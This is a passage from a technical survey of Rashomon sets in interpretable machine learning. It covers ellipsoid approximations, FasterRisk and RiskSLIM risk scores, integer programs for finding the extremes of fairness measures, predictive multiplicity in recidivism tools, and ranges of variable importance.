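The 70% is a share of the ellipsoid's volume, not the probability that the dip is real, and it depends on the tolerance. In the two-bin example, the second height is lower than the first in 98% of the ellipse. Doubling the slack reduces this to 87%, and the share would approach 50% as the slack grew further. A single good model without the dip is more informative, because it proves that the data do not require the dip. Zhong and colleagues found such models by requiring the curve to fall throughout and by drawing a curve with the dip removed.

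They also cite earlier work that attributes the jump to missing readings, which had been filled in with the average. This explanation does not fully fit the nearly empty bin, since filling in the average should put many patients at one value. Either way, the dip would have no medical meaning.

### Work since 2023

No later method has clearly replaced Zhong and colleagues' method for GAMs. The July 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still uses their work as its example for this class. Most newer research applies the ellipsoid to other models or searches for supports differently.

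Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, apply the ellipsoid method to neural networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples called prototypes. They freeze everything except the final layer, a form of logistic regression that weighs the comparisons, and put a Hessian ellipsoid around its weights. To remove a prototype that a user objects to, the program intersects the ellipsoid with the plane on which that prototype's weight is zero. If the two don't intersect, the program reports that the prototype can't be removed without losing too much accuracy.

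Their work also shows that memory limits the method. The matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 200 classes and ten prototypes per class would have 400,000 weights and need 640 gigabytes for the matrix. (Donnelly and colleagues give 5.12 terabytes, apparently confusing bits with bytes.) They reduce the number of weights to 2,000 by letting each prototype count only towards its own class.

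Turbal and colleagues use the Hessian ellipsoid to advise people rejected by a model, for instance for a loan. They look for the smallest change to an application that would lead every model in the ellipsoid to approve it. The formula for the range of a weighted sum gives the lowest score any of these models would assign, so the program does not have to check them one by one. They do not enlarge or shift the ellipsoid, so some models in the true Rashomon set may lie outside it, as in the intercept example, and could still reject the application.

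*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap in supports. For sparse generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, its method looks for every support of at most k features whose best coefficients meet the threshold. The search includes or excludes one feature at a time. At each stage, it computes a lower bound on the objective of all the models still possible and abandons the branch only if the bound exceeds the threshold. When the search finishes, the list of supports is provably complete. If the user limits the list to 1,000 supports, as Liu and Lodi do in their demonstrations, it provably contains the best 1,000.

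Liu and Lodi find many supports with one set of coefficients for each, while the ellipsoid covers many sets of coefficients for one support. In principle, their search could also choose the steps of a GAM. If the data table has a yes/no column for each possible cut point, such as "glucose is 120 or more", every column with a non-zero coefficient adds one step. The penalty would then apply to the size of the jumps instead of the heights, so the Rashomon set would differ slightly. Liu and Lodi do not test their method on GAMs, and computing a new ellipsoid for each support would still take minutes.

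## Risk scores

A risk score whose features come from cut points is a GAM with integer step heights. Averaging two score cards usually gives fractional points, so the Rashomon set is not convex and the ellipsoid method does not apply. There are finitely many ways to assign the points, but usually too many to check one by one. FasterRisk, the main algorithm for risk scores, therefore collects a pool of good score cards instead of the whole Rashomon set.

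### The problem, and why rounding falls short

Liu and colleagues look for the points w, the intercept w₀ and the multiplier m that minimize the logistic loss

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · (w · xᵢ + w₀) / m))

where xᵢ lists the features of case i, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. At most k features may have non-zero points. The points must be integers from −5 to 5, the intercept must be an integer, and m can be any positive number.

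The traditional shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients. To keep the number of features small, analysts often add an ℓ₁ penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. But a penalty strong enough to leave only a few features also shrinks the remaining coefficients, so the model fits badly even before rounding. Liu and colleagues give the example of a regression with coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first three features end up with equal weight, and the last three drop out of the model. Rounding each coefficient separately also ignores how rounding errors can cancel or compound one another.

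### RiskSLIM

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes RiskSLIM, a method that finds the best card and proves that no other card has a lower objective. It uses integer programming, which solves optimization problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The objective is the average logistic loss plus a fixed penalty for each feature. RiskSLIM has no multiplier, so m is always 1.

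The logistic loss is convex, so a plane that touches it at one point never rises above it anywhere else. RiskSLIM collects such planes and uses the highest of them at each point as an optimistic estimate of the loss. It then searches as follows:

1. Take a region of possible points and minimize the estimated objective over it, ignoring the whole-number requirement. The result is a lower bound for every card in the region.
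2. If the bound is no better than the best card found so far, discard the region.
3. If the solution contains a fraction, such as 2.4 points for age, split the region into one part with at most 2 points for age and another with at least 3.
4. If the solution consists of whole numbers, compute its true loss and add a new plane at that point.

The search can stop at any time and report how far its best card might be from the optimum. If that card has an objective of 0.40 and the lowest bound among the remaining regions is 0.38, no card can improve on it by more than 5%.

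Earlier algorithms of this type solved a complete integer problem every time they added a cutting plane. On an artificial dataset with 20 features and 50,000 cases, Ustun and Rudin found that such an algorithm stalled in its 86th round and still had a poor scorecard after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and reached it after almost four hours.

Ustun and Rudin write that RiskSLIM can solve many real problems to optimality in minutes. Liu and colleagues gave it 900 seconds for each run, and it finished on the mammography data, which have 961 cases and 14 features. On five larger datasets, it ran out of time once the card could have more than a few features:

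| Dataset | Cases | Candidate features | Timed out on cards with more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 113 | 7 features |
| Adult (income) | 32,561 | 36 | 4 features |
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 55 | 3 features |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 134 | 2 features |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 1,917 | 1 feature |

COMPAS and FICO have so many features because Liu and colleagues used every observed value of each continuous measurement as a possible cut point. Neighbouring cut points give almost identical features, which makes it hard to rule out any of those features.

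Liu and colleagues let RiskSLIM run for four days on cards with ten features, and FasterRisk still had a lower loss except on two datasets, where the losses were close. They attribute this to FasterRisk's multiplier, which RiskSLIM lacks. Without a multiplier, each point multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.7, so RiskSLIM can't represent a weaker effect. On card A, the first of the two mammography cards shown earlier, the multiplier is about 3.3, so each point multiplies the odds by only 1.36. RiskSLIM therefore proves optimality only among cards without a multiplier. An exact threshold for the Rashomon set would require the best objective in the larger class that allows multipliers.

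### How FasterRisk builds its pool

FasterRisk works with ordinary real-valued coefficients first and converts them to integers only at the end. These are its default settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Largest number of points for a feature, positive or negative | 5 |
| Models kept at each stage of the first search | 10 |
| Tolerance for the pool | 0.3 |
| Replacements tried for each removed feature | 50 |
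| Multipliers tried for each model | 20 |

The first step uses beam search to look for one good logistic regression with at most k features and coefficients between −5 and 5. Starting from a model with no features, it estimates how much each feature would reduce the loss, adds each of the ten most promising separately, and refits the coefficients. It then extends each of these ten models in the same way, keeps the ten best new models, and repeats until they have k features. Keeping ten models protects against a poor early choice, but the search can still miss the best five-feature model if none of the ten best four-feature models can be extended into it.

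**Swapping.** The second step removes one feature from the starting model, tries up to 50 replacements and refits the coefficients each time. It chooses the replacements by how steeply the loss would change if each unused feature entered the model. A new model joins the pool if its loss is at most 1.3 times that of the starting model. FasterRisk then puts the feature back and repeats this with the next one. With five features, this produces at most 5 × 50 = 250 new models.

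**Multipliers.** The third step converts each model into a card. Suppose the coefficients are 1.6, −0.7 and 0.5:

| | As they stand | Multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1.6, −0.7, 0.5 | 4.8, −2.1, 1.5 |
| Rounded to points | 2, −1, 0 or 1 | 5, −2, 1 or 2 |
| Points divided by the multiplier | 2, −1, 0 or 1 | 1.67, −0.67, 0.33 or 0.67 |
| Largest error | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The rounding method affects individual risks. If the intercept is −1, a patient with only the third feature has a risk of 38% in the original model, 27% or 50% after direct rounding, and 34% or 42% after multiplying and then rounding. The user still sees small whole numbers, because the multiplier appears only in the table that converts totals to risks.

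FasterRisk tries 20 evenly spaced multipliers, from 1 up to the value that scales the largest coefficient to 5, here 5 / 1.6 = 3.125. It rounds the scaled coefficients for each multiplier and keeps the card with the lowest logistic loss. It has to try them all because the loss can rise and fall many times as the multiplier increases.

**Rounding.** FasterRisk rounds one coefficient at a time. At each stage, it tries rounding every remaining coefficient up and down, and chooses the option that keeps the cases' totals closest to their original values, giving more weight to cases whose loss could change quickly. Suppose the coefficients are 4.8, −2.1 and 1.5, and the first two have already been rounded to 5 and −2. The total for a patient with all three features is now 0.3 too high. Rounding 1.5 down to 1 would make it 0.2 too low, while rounding up to 2 would make it 0.8 too high. For a patient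 with only the third feature, the two options are equally bad. FasterRisk therefore chooses 1 if any patient has the third feature together with at least one of the others.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this procedure can add to the total loss:

increase ≤ √( n · Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ · xᵢⱼ)² · uⱼ · (1 − uⱼ) )

Here n is the number of cases, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for case i, uⱼ is the fractional part of coefficient j, and lᵢ, which is always below 1, is the steepest slope that the loss of case i could have during rounding. The product uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) is zero when coefficient j is a whole number and largest, at 0.25, when it is halfway between two integers. A multiplier of 3 also divides every xᵢⱼ by 3 and its square by 9. In the example, each term of the sum falls to at most a ninth of its earlier value, so the bound falls to at most a third.

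The bound can still be loose. If every lᵢ is 0.5 and each case has one feature whose coefficient is halfway between integers, the bound allows the average loss to rise by 0.25, which is more than half of Card A's average training loss of about 0.47. The bound is mainly useful as a general guarantee, since a program can compute the actual loss of each finished card.

FasterRisk finished within five minutes on every dataset that Liu and colleagues tested, including one with 2,024 features. They also varied most of the default settings and found little effect on accuracy. They measured only the quality of the best card in those tests, not how the settings change the rest of the pool.

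### What the pool contains

Liu and colleagues print the 12 cards with the lowest training loss from the mammography pool. The table shows four of them, including cards A and B from the start of this reference. The last row gives the risk for the same 50-year-old patient as before, assuming the lesion's margin is not obscured.

| Item | Card A (1st) | 2nd | Card B (9th) | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
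| Oval shape | −2 | – | – | – |
| Lobular shape | – | 1 | – | – |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed margin | −5 | −3 | −5 | −5 |
| Obscured margin | – | – | – | −1 |
| Spiculated margin | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | – | – | 1 | – |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Training loss | 357.77 | 357.86 | 359.10 | 359.34 |
| Test AUC | 0.853 | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Risk for the patient | 22.8% | 26.8% | 34.6% | 34.2% |

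The training losses differ by less than half a percent, and the card with the highest test AUC of the 12 ranks tenth by training loss. An analyst therefore has little statistical reason to prefer one of these cards over another.

Irregular shape, circumscribed margin and age 60 or over appear on all 12 cards, but this does not prove that every good card needs them. The search must have started from the second card's five features, because only that set is within one swap of all the others. Every other card keeps four of those five features. A card that replaced both lobular shape and spiculated margin, for example with oval shape and obscured margin, could not enter the pool however well it fitted. Card A came from a swap but had a lower loss than the second card after rounding, so the pool also helps to find a better single card.

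The pool is therefore a sample of the Rashomon set near one model. With 14 features, there are 2,002 ways to choose five, and the search can reach at most 46 of them, the starting set and 45 swaps. With the bank data's 55 features, it can reach at most 251 of about 3.5 million. The pool also has only one card for each support, although five features can receive non-zero points in 100,000 ways and several of these may give a good card. Liu and colleagues call the models they are sampling the "Rashomon set", but they do not measure what share of that set the pool recovers.

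Some of the cards in the pool are duplicates or near-duplicates. Two of the 12 mammography cards differ from two others only because they give points for being 30 or over instead of subtracting them for being under 30, so only ten are distinct. On a Dutch dataset about reoffending, ten of the 12 best cards differ only in the cut-off for a person's age at their first penal case, which is always around 23. That dataset offers up to 1,000 cut points for this measurement, and features nearly identical to a good one tend to be good replacements. A user who wants different explanations would have to look further down the list or group similar features first.

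The default tolerance of 0.3 applies to the real-valued models before rounding, so a finished card can exceed the limit. It is also very wide. On the Dutch data, the best card has a loss of 9,227 on about 16,000 training cases, which puts the threshold near 12,000, but giving every person a risk of 50% would have a loss of only 11,090. The printed cards are much better than the tolerance requires because Liu and colleagues show only the top 12. A user who wants a narrower tolerance can discard the finished cards above the corresponding threshold, but FasterRisk does not guarantee that it finds the best card, so a threshold based on the best card found may be too high.

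### Choosing a score for intensive care

*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) adapts FasterRisk to predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The adapted method, GroupFasterRisk, adds two kinds of constraint. The first limits the number of underlying variables as well as the number of features. FasterRisk counts "age at most 45" and "age at most 60" as two features, although a nurse has to look up the patient's age only once. The second makes the risk move in only one direction as a variable increases. For example, the risk can never fall as a variable rises if none of the variable's points are positive, because each feature tests whether the value is at or below a cut point.

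Zhu and colleagues trained their scores on 30,238 patients from a Boston hospital, using 49 candidate variables, and tested them on a separate database of more than 100,000 patients from other US hospitals. They compared them with scores already in use:

| Score | Variables | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 |
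| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | 0.873 |

These cards are larger than the mammography cards. Zhu and colleagues print a 15-variable card on which age has five levels, from 0 points at 45 or under to 13 points above 80. Being on a ventilator adds 9 points, and a total of 67 means a 50% risk of death. Training took at most two hours on a laptop.

Before the search, clinicians can set the number of variables on the card, the range of points and the direction of each effect. In one case, an unconstrained card gave patients with a Glasgow Coma Score of 3, the lowest level of consciousness, a lower risk than patients with a score of 6. Zhu and colleagues say this reflected the training data but contradicted medical knowledge. Requiring the risk to fall as consciousness improves, along with similar constraints on other variables, removed the problem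 and slightly raised the AUC at other hospitals, from 0.840 to 0.844 for cards with ten variables.

After the search, clinicians can compare the cards and choose one that fits their knowledge and the measurements they have. Missing data can rule out a score. For example, Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE for the Boston patients because the database lacked usable admission diagnoses. The user sets how many cards the algorithm returns, and a viewer called Riskomon displays many of them together. However, the main comparisons test one card of each size, so they measure the accuracy of the selected cards, not the variety of the pool or how well clinicians choose from it.

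A card for a specific group of patients also needs enough data. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ten-variable card on only the 3,505 Boston patients with sepsis, its AUC for sepsis patients elsewhere was 0.684, compared with 0.734 for OASIS and 0.776 for the card they had trained on all patients.

Researchers have also used FasterRisk in other areas of medicine. *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality* presents a score that uses seven predictors to estimate the risk of death within 90 days of receiving an implanted heart pump. The estimates range from 3.6% to 75%.

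### The missing exact algorithm

As of late 2026, no published algorithm appears to enumerate the Rashomon set of risk scores exactly, the way TreeFARMS and SORTD do for trees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes enumeration as generally intractable and cites beam search as the approach for sparse integer models. Other recent work looks for individual risk scores. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) finds one integer score that is most useful for decisions at chosen risk levels. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) uses integer programs to find scoring systems with extreme properties without enumerating the set.

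Liu and Lodi's complete search for supports could be a first step toward finding every good card. Dividing a card's points by its multiplier gives real-valued coefficients, so if the best real-valued coefficients for a support miss the threshold, no card with that support can meet it. If both searches use the same objective, a complete list of the supports that pass would therefore include every support that a good card could use. An algorithm would still have to find all the acceptable points for each support.

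Brute force may be enough for small datasets. There are about 200 million ways to give non-zero points to five of the 14 mammography features, so a program that fitted the intercept and multiplier for 1,000 of them per second would finish in a little over two days. Researchers could then use the results to measure the recall of FasterRisk's pool on at least one real dataset.

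## Finding the extremes of a property without listing the models

Some questions about a Rashomon set concern only two of its members. To learn how differently good models treat men and women, for example, an analyst can look for the member that favours men most and the member that favours women most. This works even for classes such as risk scores, whose full sets no published algorithm enumerates. If φ(f) is the property of interest, the search solves

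minimize φ(f) subject to f in F, loss(f) ≤ θ and size(f) ≤ α

and then maximizes φ(f) under the same conditions. Here F is the model class, θ is the threshold and α is a limit on the model's size. The two solutions give the range of the property across the set, with an actual model at each end.

### What a solver's bound proves

A general integer-programming solver can often do the search for small interpretable models. Like RiskSLIM, it keeps improving its best solution while tightening a bound on what any solution could achieve. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, better algorithms and hardware have made such solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

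A solver that runs out of time still gives bounds on the range of φ. Suppose φ is men's approval rate minus women's, and the minimization stops with a model at 0.08 and a lower bound of 0.03. The smallest gap in the Rashomon set is then between 0.03 and 0.08. If the maximization stops with a model at 0.20 and an upper bound of 0.26, the largest gap is between 0.20 and 0.26. This may be all the analyst needs, because a lower bound above zero proves that every good model in the class approves men at a higher rate than women.

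If the solver also ran out of time while looking for the lowest loss, the threshold may be too high, which would make the set larger than the true one. The bounds still hold for the true set because the larger set contains it, but the models found at the two extremes may not belong to the true set.

### Integer programs for two model classes

In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues use this approach to find the extremes of two measures of unfairness. *Statistical parity* is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. *Equal opportunity* is the difference between their true positive rates, the share of actual positives that the model predicts correctly. Each measure is zero when the two groups' rates are equal.

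Their first model class is the *scoring system*, which adds up integer points like a risk score but predicts yes or no, depending on whether the total exceeds a cutoff. Their program extends SLIM, which is related to RiskSLIM and minimizes classification errors. Its unknowns include the number of points for each feature and, for each case, a zᵢ that is 1 if the system misclassifies the case and 0 otherwise. At most α features can have non-zero points, and the average of the zᵢ can't exceed the threshold.

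The prediction for case i is 1 − zᵢ if the true outcome is positive and zᵢ if it is negative. Both measures of unfairness are therefore weighted sums of the zᵢ plus a constant, so a linear solver can minimize or maximize them.

The program must also make each zᵢ agree with the points. Let sᵢ be the amount by which case i's total falls on the correct side of the cutoff, so that a negative sᵢ means an error. With a large constant M and a small margin γ, the conditions are

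M · zᵢ ≥ γ − sᵢ

M · (1 − zᵢ) ≥ sᵢ

The first forces zᵢ to be 1 when the prediction is wrong, and the second forces it to be 0 when the prediction is right. SLIM needs only the first, because it minimizes errors and a false error would raise the total. Minimizing unfairness requires both, because recording a correct prediction as an error would flip the prediction used to calculate unfairness, which could lower the result without changing any points.

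The second class is the *decision diagram*, a decision tree whose branches can merge, so different answers can lead to the same later question. In Langlade and colleagues' diagrams, each question compares a weighted sum of features with a cutoff. A single question can therefore be an entire scoring system, which makes these diagrams much harder to read than the trees described earlier. The program chooses up to 12 questions on five levels, their weights and the links between them, and it tracks each case from the first question to a prediction. Here α limits the number of questions.

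Both programs count actual classification errors. Earlier searches for extremes used smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss, which gives errors unequal weight. An error adds 4.6 to the logistic loss if the model gave the true outcome a probability of 1%, but only 0.7 if the probability was 49%. A model with few errors can therefore exceed a limit on logistic loss if some of those errors are confident. Langlade and colleagues argue that methods based on such substitutes tend to underestimate the size of the set and the range of unfairness within it.

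### Ranges of unfairness

The experiments use income records for 32,561 Americans, payment records for 29,986 credit-card clients in Taiwan, and a version of the COMPAS dataset with 7,214 people. To keep exact solutions feasible, Langlade and colleagues trained on random samples of 500 cases and averaged the results over five samples.

They set the threshold a chosen percentage of the way from the best model's error rate to the error rate of always predicting the more common outcome. If these rates are 15% and 25%, their "20%" set allows models with error rates up to 17%. The table shows the average lowest and highest statistical parity on the credit-card data. Negative values mean the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

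| Class and size limit | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set | 20% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, 9 coefficients | no models | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.124 to −0.009 | −0.176 to 0.053 |
| Scoring system, 15 coefficients | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
| Decision diagram, 4 questions | −0.272 to 0.181 | −0.273 to 0.197 | −0.292 to 0.202 | −0.312 to 0.215 |
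| Decision diagram, 7 questions | −0.279 to 0.193 | −0.280 to 0.200 | −0.310 to 0.229 | −0.330 to 0.244 |

Even at the narrowest tolerance, 1%, the gap between women and men varies widely among models with 15 coefficients and can go in either direction. Always predicting the more common outcome makes at most 250 errors in 500 cases, so the best model makes no more than 250. A model within 1% of the best can therefore make at most two more errors than it does.

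A tighter size limit narrows the range. With nine coefficients, even the highest value in the 10% set is negative on average, at −0.009 over five samples with a standard deviation of 0.108. Such a large spread is possible only if the highest value was above zero in at least one sample, so Langlade and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" under these limits. The solver certifies the range for each sample of 500 people, not the sign of the average or the result for the full dataset.

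The evidence is clearer on COMPAS, where scoring systems in the 20% set with five coefficients predicted reoffending more often for African Americans than for other people, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average. Which group a model favours can also depend on the measure. On the income data, all scoring systems in the 20% set with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high incomes more often for men, but some favoured women on equal opportunity.

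Each run had a limit of one hour of processor time. When a run did not finish, Langlade and colleagues restarted it from a solution to a stricter version of the problem, and every run reached a proven optimum after at most five such rounds. They do not report times for individual runs. The credit-card data have 21 features, so finding both extremes for all 22 size limits, four tolerances and five samples requires solving 880 programs for one measure of unfairness.

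### Listing first and filtering afterwards

The alternative is to list the models and measure the property for each. Arslan and colleagues did this with SORTD, which lists trees from best to worst. They took the ten million best trees of depth 4 or less, with a leaf penalty of 0.001, and computed equal opportunity for each.

On a bank-marketing dataset, at least one of these trees had no gap between the groups. On the income data, every tree had a gap of at least two percentage points. On COMPAS, giving up 0.5% in accuracy reduced the gap from 7 points to 2.5, the lowest value among the ten million trees.

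These minimums apply only to the trees on the list, and a fairer tree could come later. Like TreeFARMS, SORTD by default leaves out trees with a leaf that predicts the less common outcome, and some of these might be fairer.

Arslan and colleagues also compared how quickly the two approaches find the tree with the best objective among those of depth 3 or less with an equal-opportunity gap of at most 1%. STreeD, the solver that SORTD uses to find its first tree, can search for this tree directly. SORTD instead lists 100,000 trees at a time and stops at the first one that qualifies. The table gives average times in seconds for six of the 14 datasets.

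| Dataset | Cases | Features | Direct search | List and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 70 | 32 | 3 |
| Online students (OULAD) | 21,562 | 46 | 17 | 7 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 47 | 8 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 45,715 | 129 | 36 | 58 |
| US census income (KDD) | 284,556 | 118 | 27 | 134 |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 59 | 9 | 79 |

Direct search was faster on eight datasets, filtering was faster on three, and their times were too close to distinguish on the other three. The comparison is approximate because STreeD had no leaf penalty and could choose the less common outcome for a leaf. Filtering does best when a fair tree appears early in the list.

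Optimization is usually the better choice for one fixed question, such as whether a less discriminatory model exists. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, as Dai and colleagues describe it, a company can be liable for using a discriminatory model if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need. For a given model class and tolerance, a solver can either find such an alternative or prove that none exists. A random draw from the Rashomon set is a poor substitute, since Dai and colleagues found that it is typically much less fair than the fairest model in the set.

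A stored set is more useful when an analyst has many questions or can't foresee them. Checking another property then takes one pass through the models, while optimization requires solving two new problems and works only if the solver can handle the property. Jabbar Zare and colleagues note that methods without enumeration work only for particular properties and model classes. The extremes also don't show what is typical. The range could be −0.236 to 0.137 whether half the models are close to zero or only one in a million is.

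### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Optimization can also measure how often good models disagree about individuals. Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures in 2020, both of which compare the members of a Rashomon set R with a baseline model f₀, usually the best one:

- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of cases on which any single member of R disagrees with f₀.
- **Ambiguity** is the share of cases on which at least one member of R disagrees with f₀.

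Computing discrepancy requires one integer program, which maximizes the number of predictions that differ from the baseline's while keeping the loss within the threshold. Computing ambiguity requires one program for each case, which finds the lowest loss a model can have while reversing the baseline's prediction for that case. The case is ambiguous if this loss is within the threshold. These lowest losses don't depend on the tolerance, so the same results give the ambiguity for every tolerance.

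Discrepancy can be large even if every model is accurate. With two possible outcomes, models can disagree about a case only if exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement = error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × share that both get wrong

Two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases disagree on 20% if they never make the same mistake, and on none if they make all the same mistakes. A model in a Rashomon set with additive tolerance δ disagrees with the best model at a rate of at most δ plus twice the best model's error rate. If the best model is wrong on 25% of cases, this limit is at least half of all cases, however small the tolerance.

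Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. If ten models are each wrong about a different ten people out of 100, any two models disagree about 20 people, so the discrepancy is 20%. But each person gets a wrong prediction from one model and a correct one from the other nine, so the ambiguity is 100%.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) computes the range of risks that competing probabilistic models give each person. It counts a case as ambiguous if the risk can change by more than a chosen amount. On rearrest data, cases were ambiguous for 39% of African Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. The results depended on whether the paper defined good models by loss, by AUC or by how well predicted risks matched actual rates.

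### People whose prediction depends on the model

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo study disagreement in a real setting. Prisons in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison after release. Singh and Castillo trained alternative scoring systems on its 43 features and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019.

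An extension of Langlade and colleagues' program minimized the largest difference in error rates between any two groups, defined by age, sex and nationality. It also required every coefficient to be zero or positive, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Ten sets of runs produced 78 scoring systems whose balanced error was within one percentage point of the lowest found in the same set.

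All 78 systems made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test data. For the other 560 or so, whose scores were mostly close to the cutoff, the prediction depended on which system the prison used. Two systems picked at random agreed on 91% of people, even though their coefficients varied widely.

This is far more agreement than accuracy alone guarantees. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on the average agreement of any group of models. Models reach this limit when their errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. If each of the 78 systems were wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the scores the search started from, the limit would be only 54%. The actual systems agreed more because they tended to misjudge the same people. The shared requirements on fairness and coefficients may also have made them more alike.

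Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the systems assigns. Compared with the starting scores, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%, though RisCanvi itself misses 84%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, which is about the accuracy of predicting that no one would reoffend. The main argument for the policy is therefore that doubts about a punitive decision should favour the prisoner.

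The 30% figure is the ambiguity among the 78 systems the solver happened to find, not across the full Rashomon set. The solver did not reach a proven optimum in either the search for the best score or the search for fairer ones. Other good models might reverse the predictions for some of the remaining 1,300 or so people. To rule this out, a solver would have to prove for each person that no model within the threshold gives a different prediction. At two hours per person, the time limit for each fairness search in this study, that would take more than three months, and some of the proofs might still be unfinished.

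## Ranges of variable importance across the set

Good models can depend on different features, as Breiman's three regressions did. For each feature, an analyst can report its lowest and highest importance across the models in the Rashomon set. This requires a way to measure a feature's importance in a single model and a way to find the extremes of that measure across the set.

### Permutation importance

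To measure *permutation importance*, an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much worse the model then predicts. Shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the outcome but keeps the feature's overall distribution. The analyst does not retrain the model. Breiman introduced the idea for random forests, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* extends it to any model, as a ratio:

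importance = loss after shuffling / loss before shuffling

A ratio of 1 means the model does not depend on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model reverses the feature's relationship with the outcome, but in many such cases a model that ignores the feature predicts at least as well.

Suppose 10 patients have breast lesions. Five of the lesions have an irregular shape, and four of these are malignant. Of the other five, one is malignant. A tree that predicts malignant for irregular lesions makes two errors, so its loss is 0.2. To measure the importance of shape, we replace each patient's shape with that of each of the other nine patients in turn. For the eight patients that the tree classified correctly, five of the nine replacement shapes lead to an error. For the two it misclassified, four of the nine lead to an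 error. The average number of errors is (8 × 5 + 2 × 4) / 9 = 5.33, which gives a loss of 0.533. The importance of shape is the ratio of this loss to the original, 0.533 / 0.2 = 2.67.

A second tree also makes two errors, but it splits on age and ignores shape, so the importance of shape for this tree is exactly 1. An analyst who has only one of the two trees could conclude that shape is essential or that it is irrelevant, depending on which tree it is.

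Importance can also be the difference between the two losses, which is 0.333 here. The choice matters most when comparing datasets. If shuffling raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.10 on one dataset and from 0.20 to 0.28 on another, the difference is 0.08 on both, but the ratio is 5 on the first and 1.4 on the second.

Shuffling can also create impossible cases. The COMPAS data have separate yes/no features for "under 21" and "under 46", so shuffling only the first can produce a person who is under 21 but not under 46. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici describe a conditional version that measures only the information a feature adds to the others. By that measure, a feature that others largely duplicate has little importance, even in a model that uses it heavily.

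### Model class reliance

*Model class reliance* is the range of importance across the Rashomon set R:

[ lowest importance of any f in R, highest importance of any f in R ]

If the lower end of a feature's importance range is high, every good model in the class depends on the feature. If the upper end is low, no good model depends on it much, and an analyst can drop it with little loss in performance, whichever model they choose later. A wide range means some good models depend heavily on the feature while others depend on it much less. In the example of the 10 patients, the range for shape runs at least from 1 to 2.67.

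Like any summary of the set, the range depends on the tolerance and on the model class, including the available cut points. It does not depend on which algorithm the analyst would have used to pick a model. Importance concerns prediction rather than causation, so a high value at the lower end of the range does not mean that changing the feature would change the outcome.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici used the range to study COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that US courts have used for the people in the dataset of the same name. Its formula is secret, so they fitted flexible models to predict the score, then computed how much any good model could depend on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unrecorded stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This inference requires only that at least one good model in their class depends on race and sex as much as the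 secret formula does, even if the formula is not in the class.

### Computing the range for trees

For sparse decision trees, a feature's lowest and highest importance are equally hard to find by optimization, because the trees are discrete and their splits interact. But once TreeFARMS has enumerated the Rashomon set, a program can compute each feature's importance in every tree and keep the lowest and highest values.

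Xin and colleagues modify the measure by adding the leaf penalty to both losses in the ratio, which moves every value towards 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the importance of shape in the two-leaf tree above falls from 2.67 to 0.553 / 0.22 = 2.5. To save time, they also swap values between the first and second halves of the dataset instead of trying all pairings, so the result depends somewhat on the order of the rows.

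With a leaf penalty of 0.01 and a tolerance of 5%, features based on the number of prior offences had high maximum importance on COMPAS, which means that some good trees depend on them heavily. On the Bar coupon data, the features for going to bars one to three times a month and four to eight times a month had noticeably higher minimum and maximum importance than the other features. The same was true of the corresponding coffee house features on the Coffee House data.

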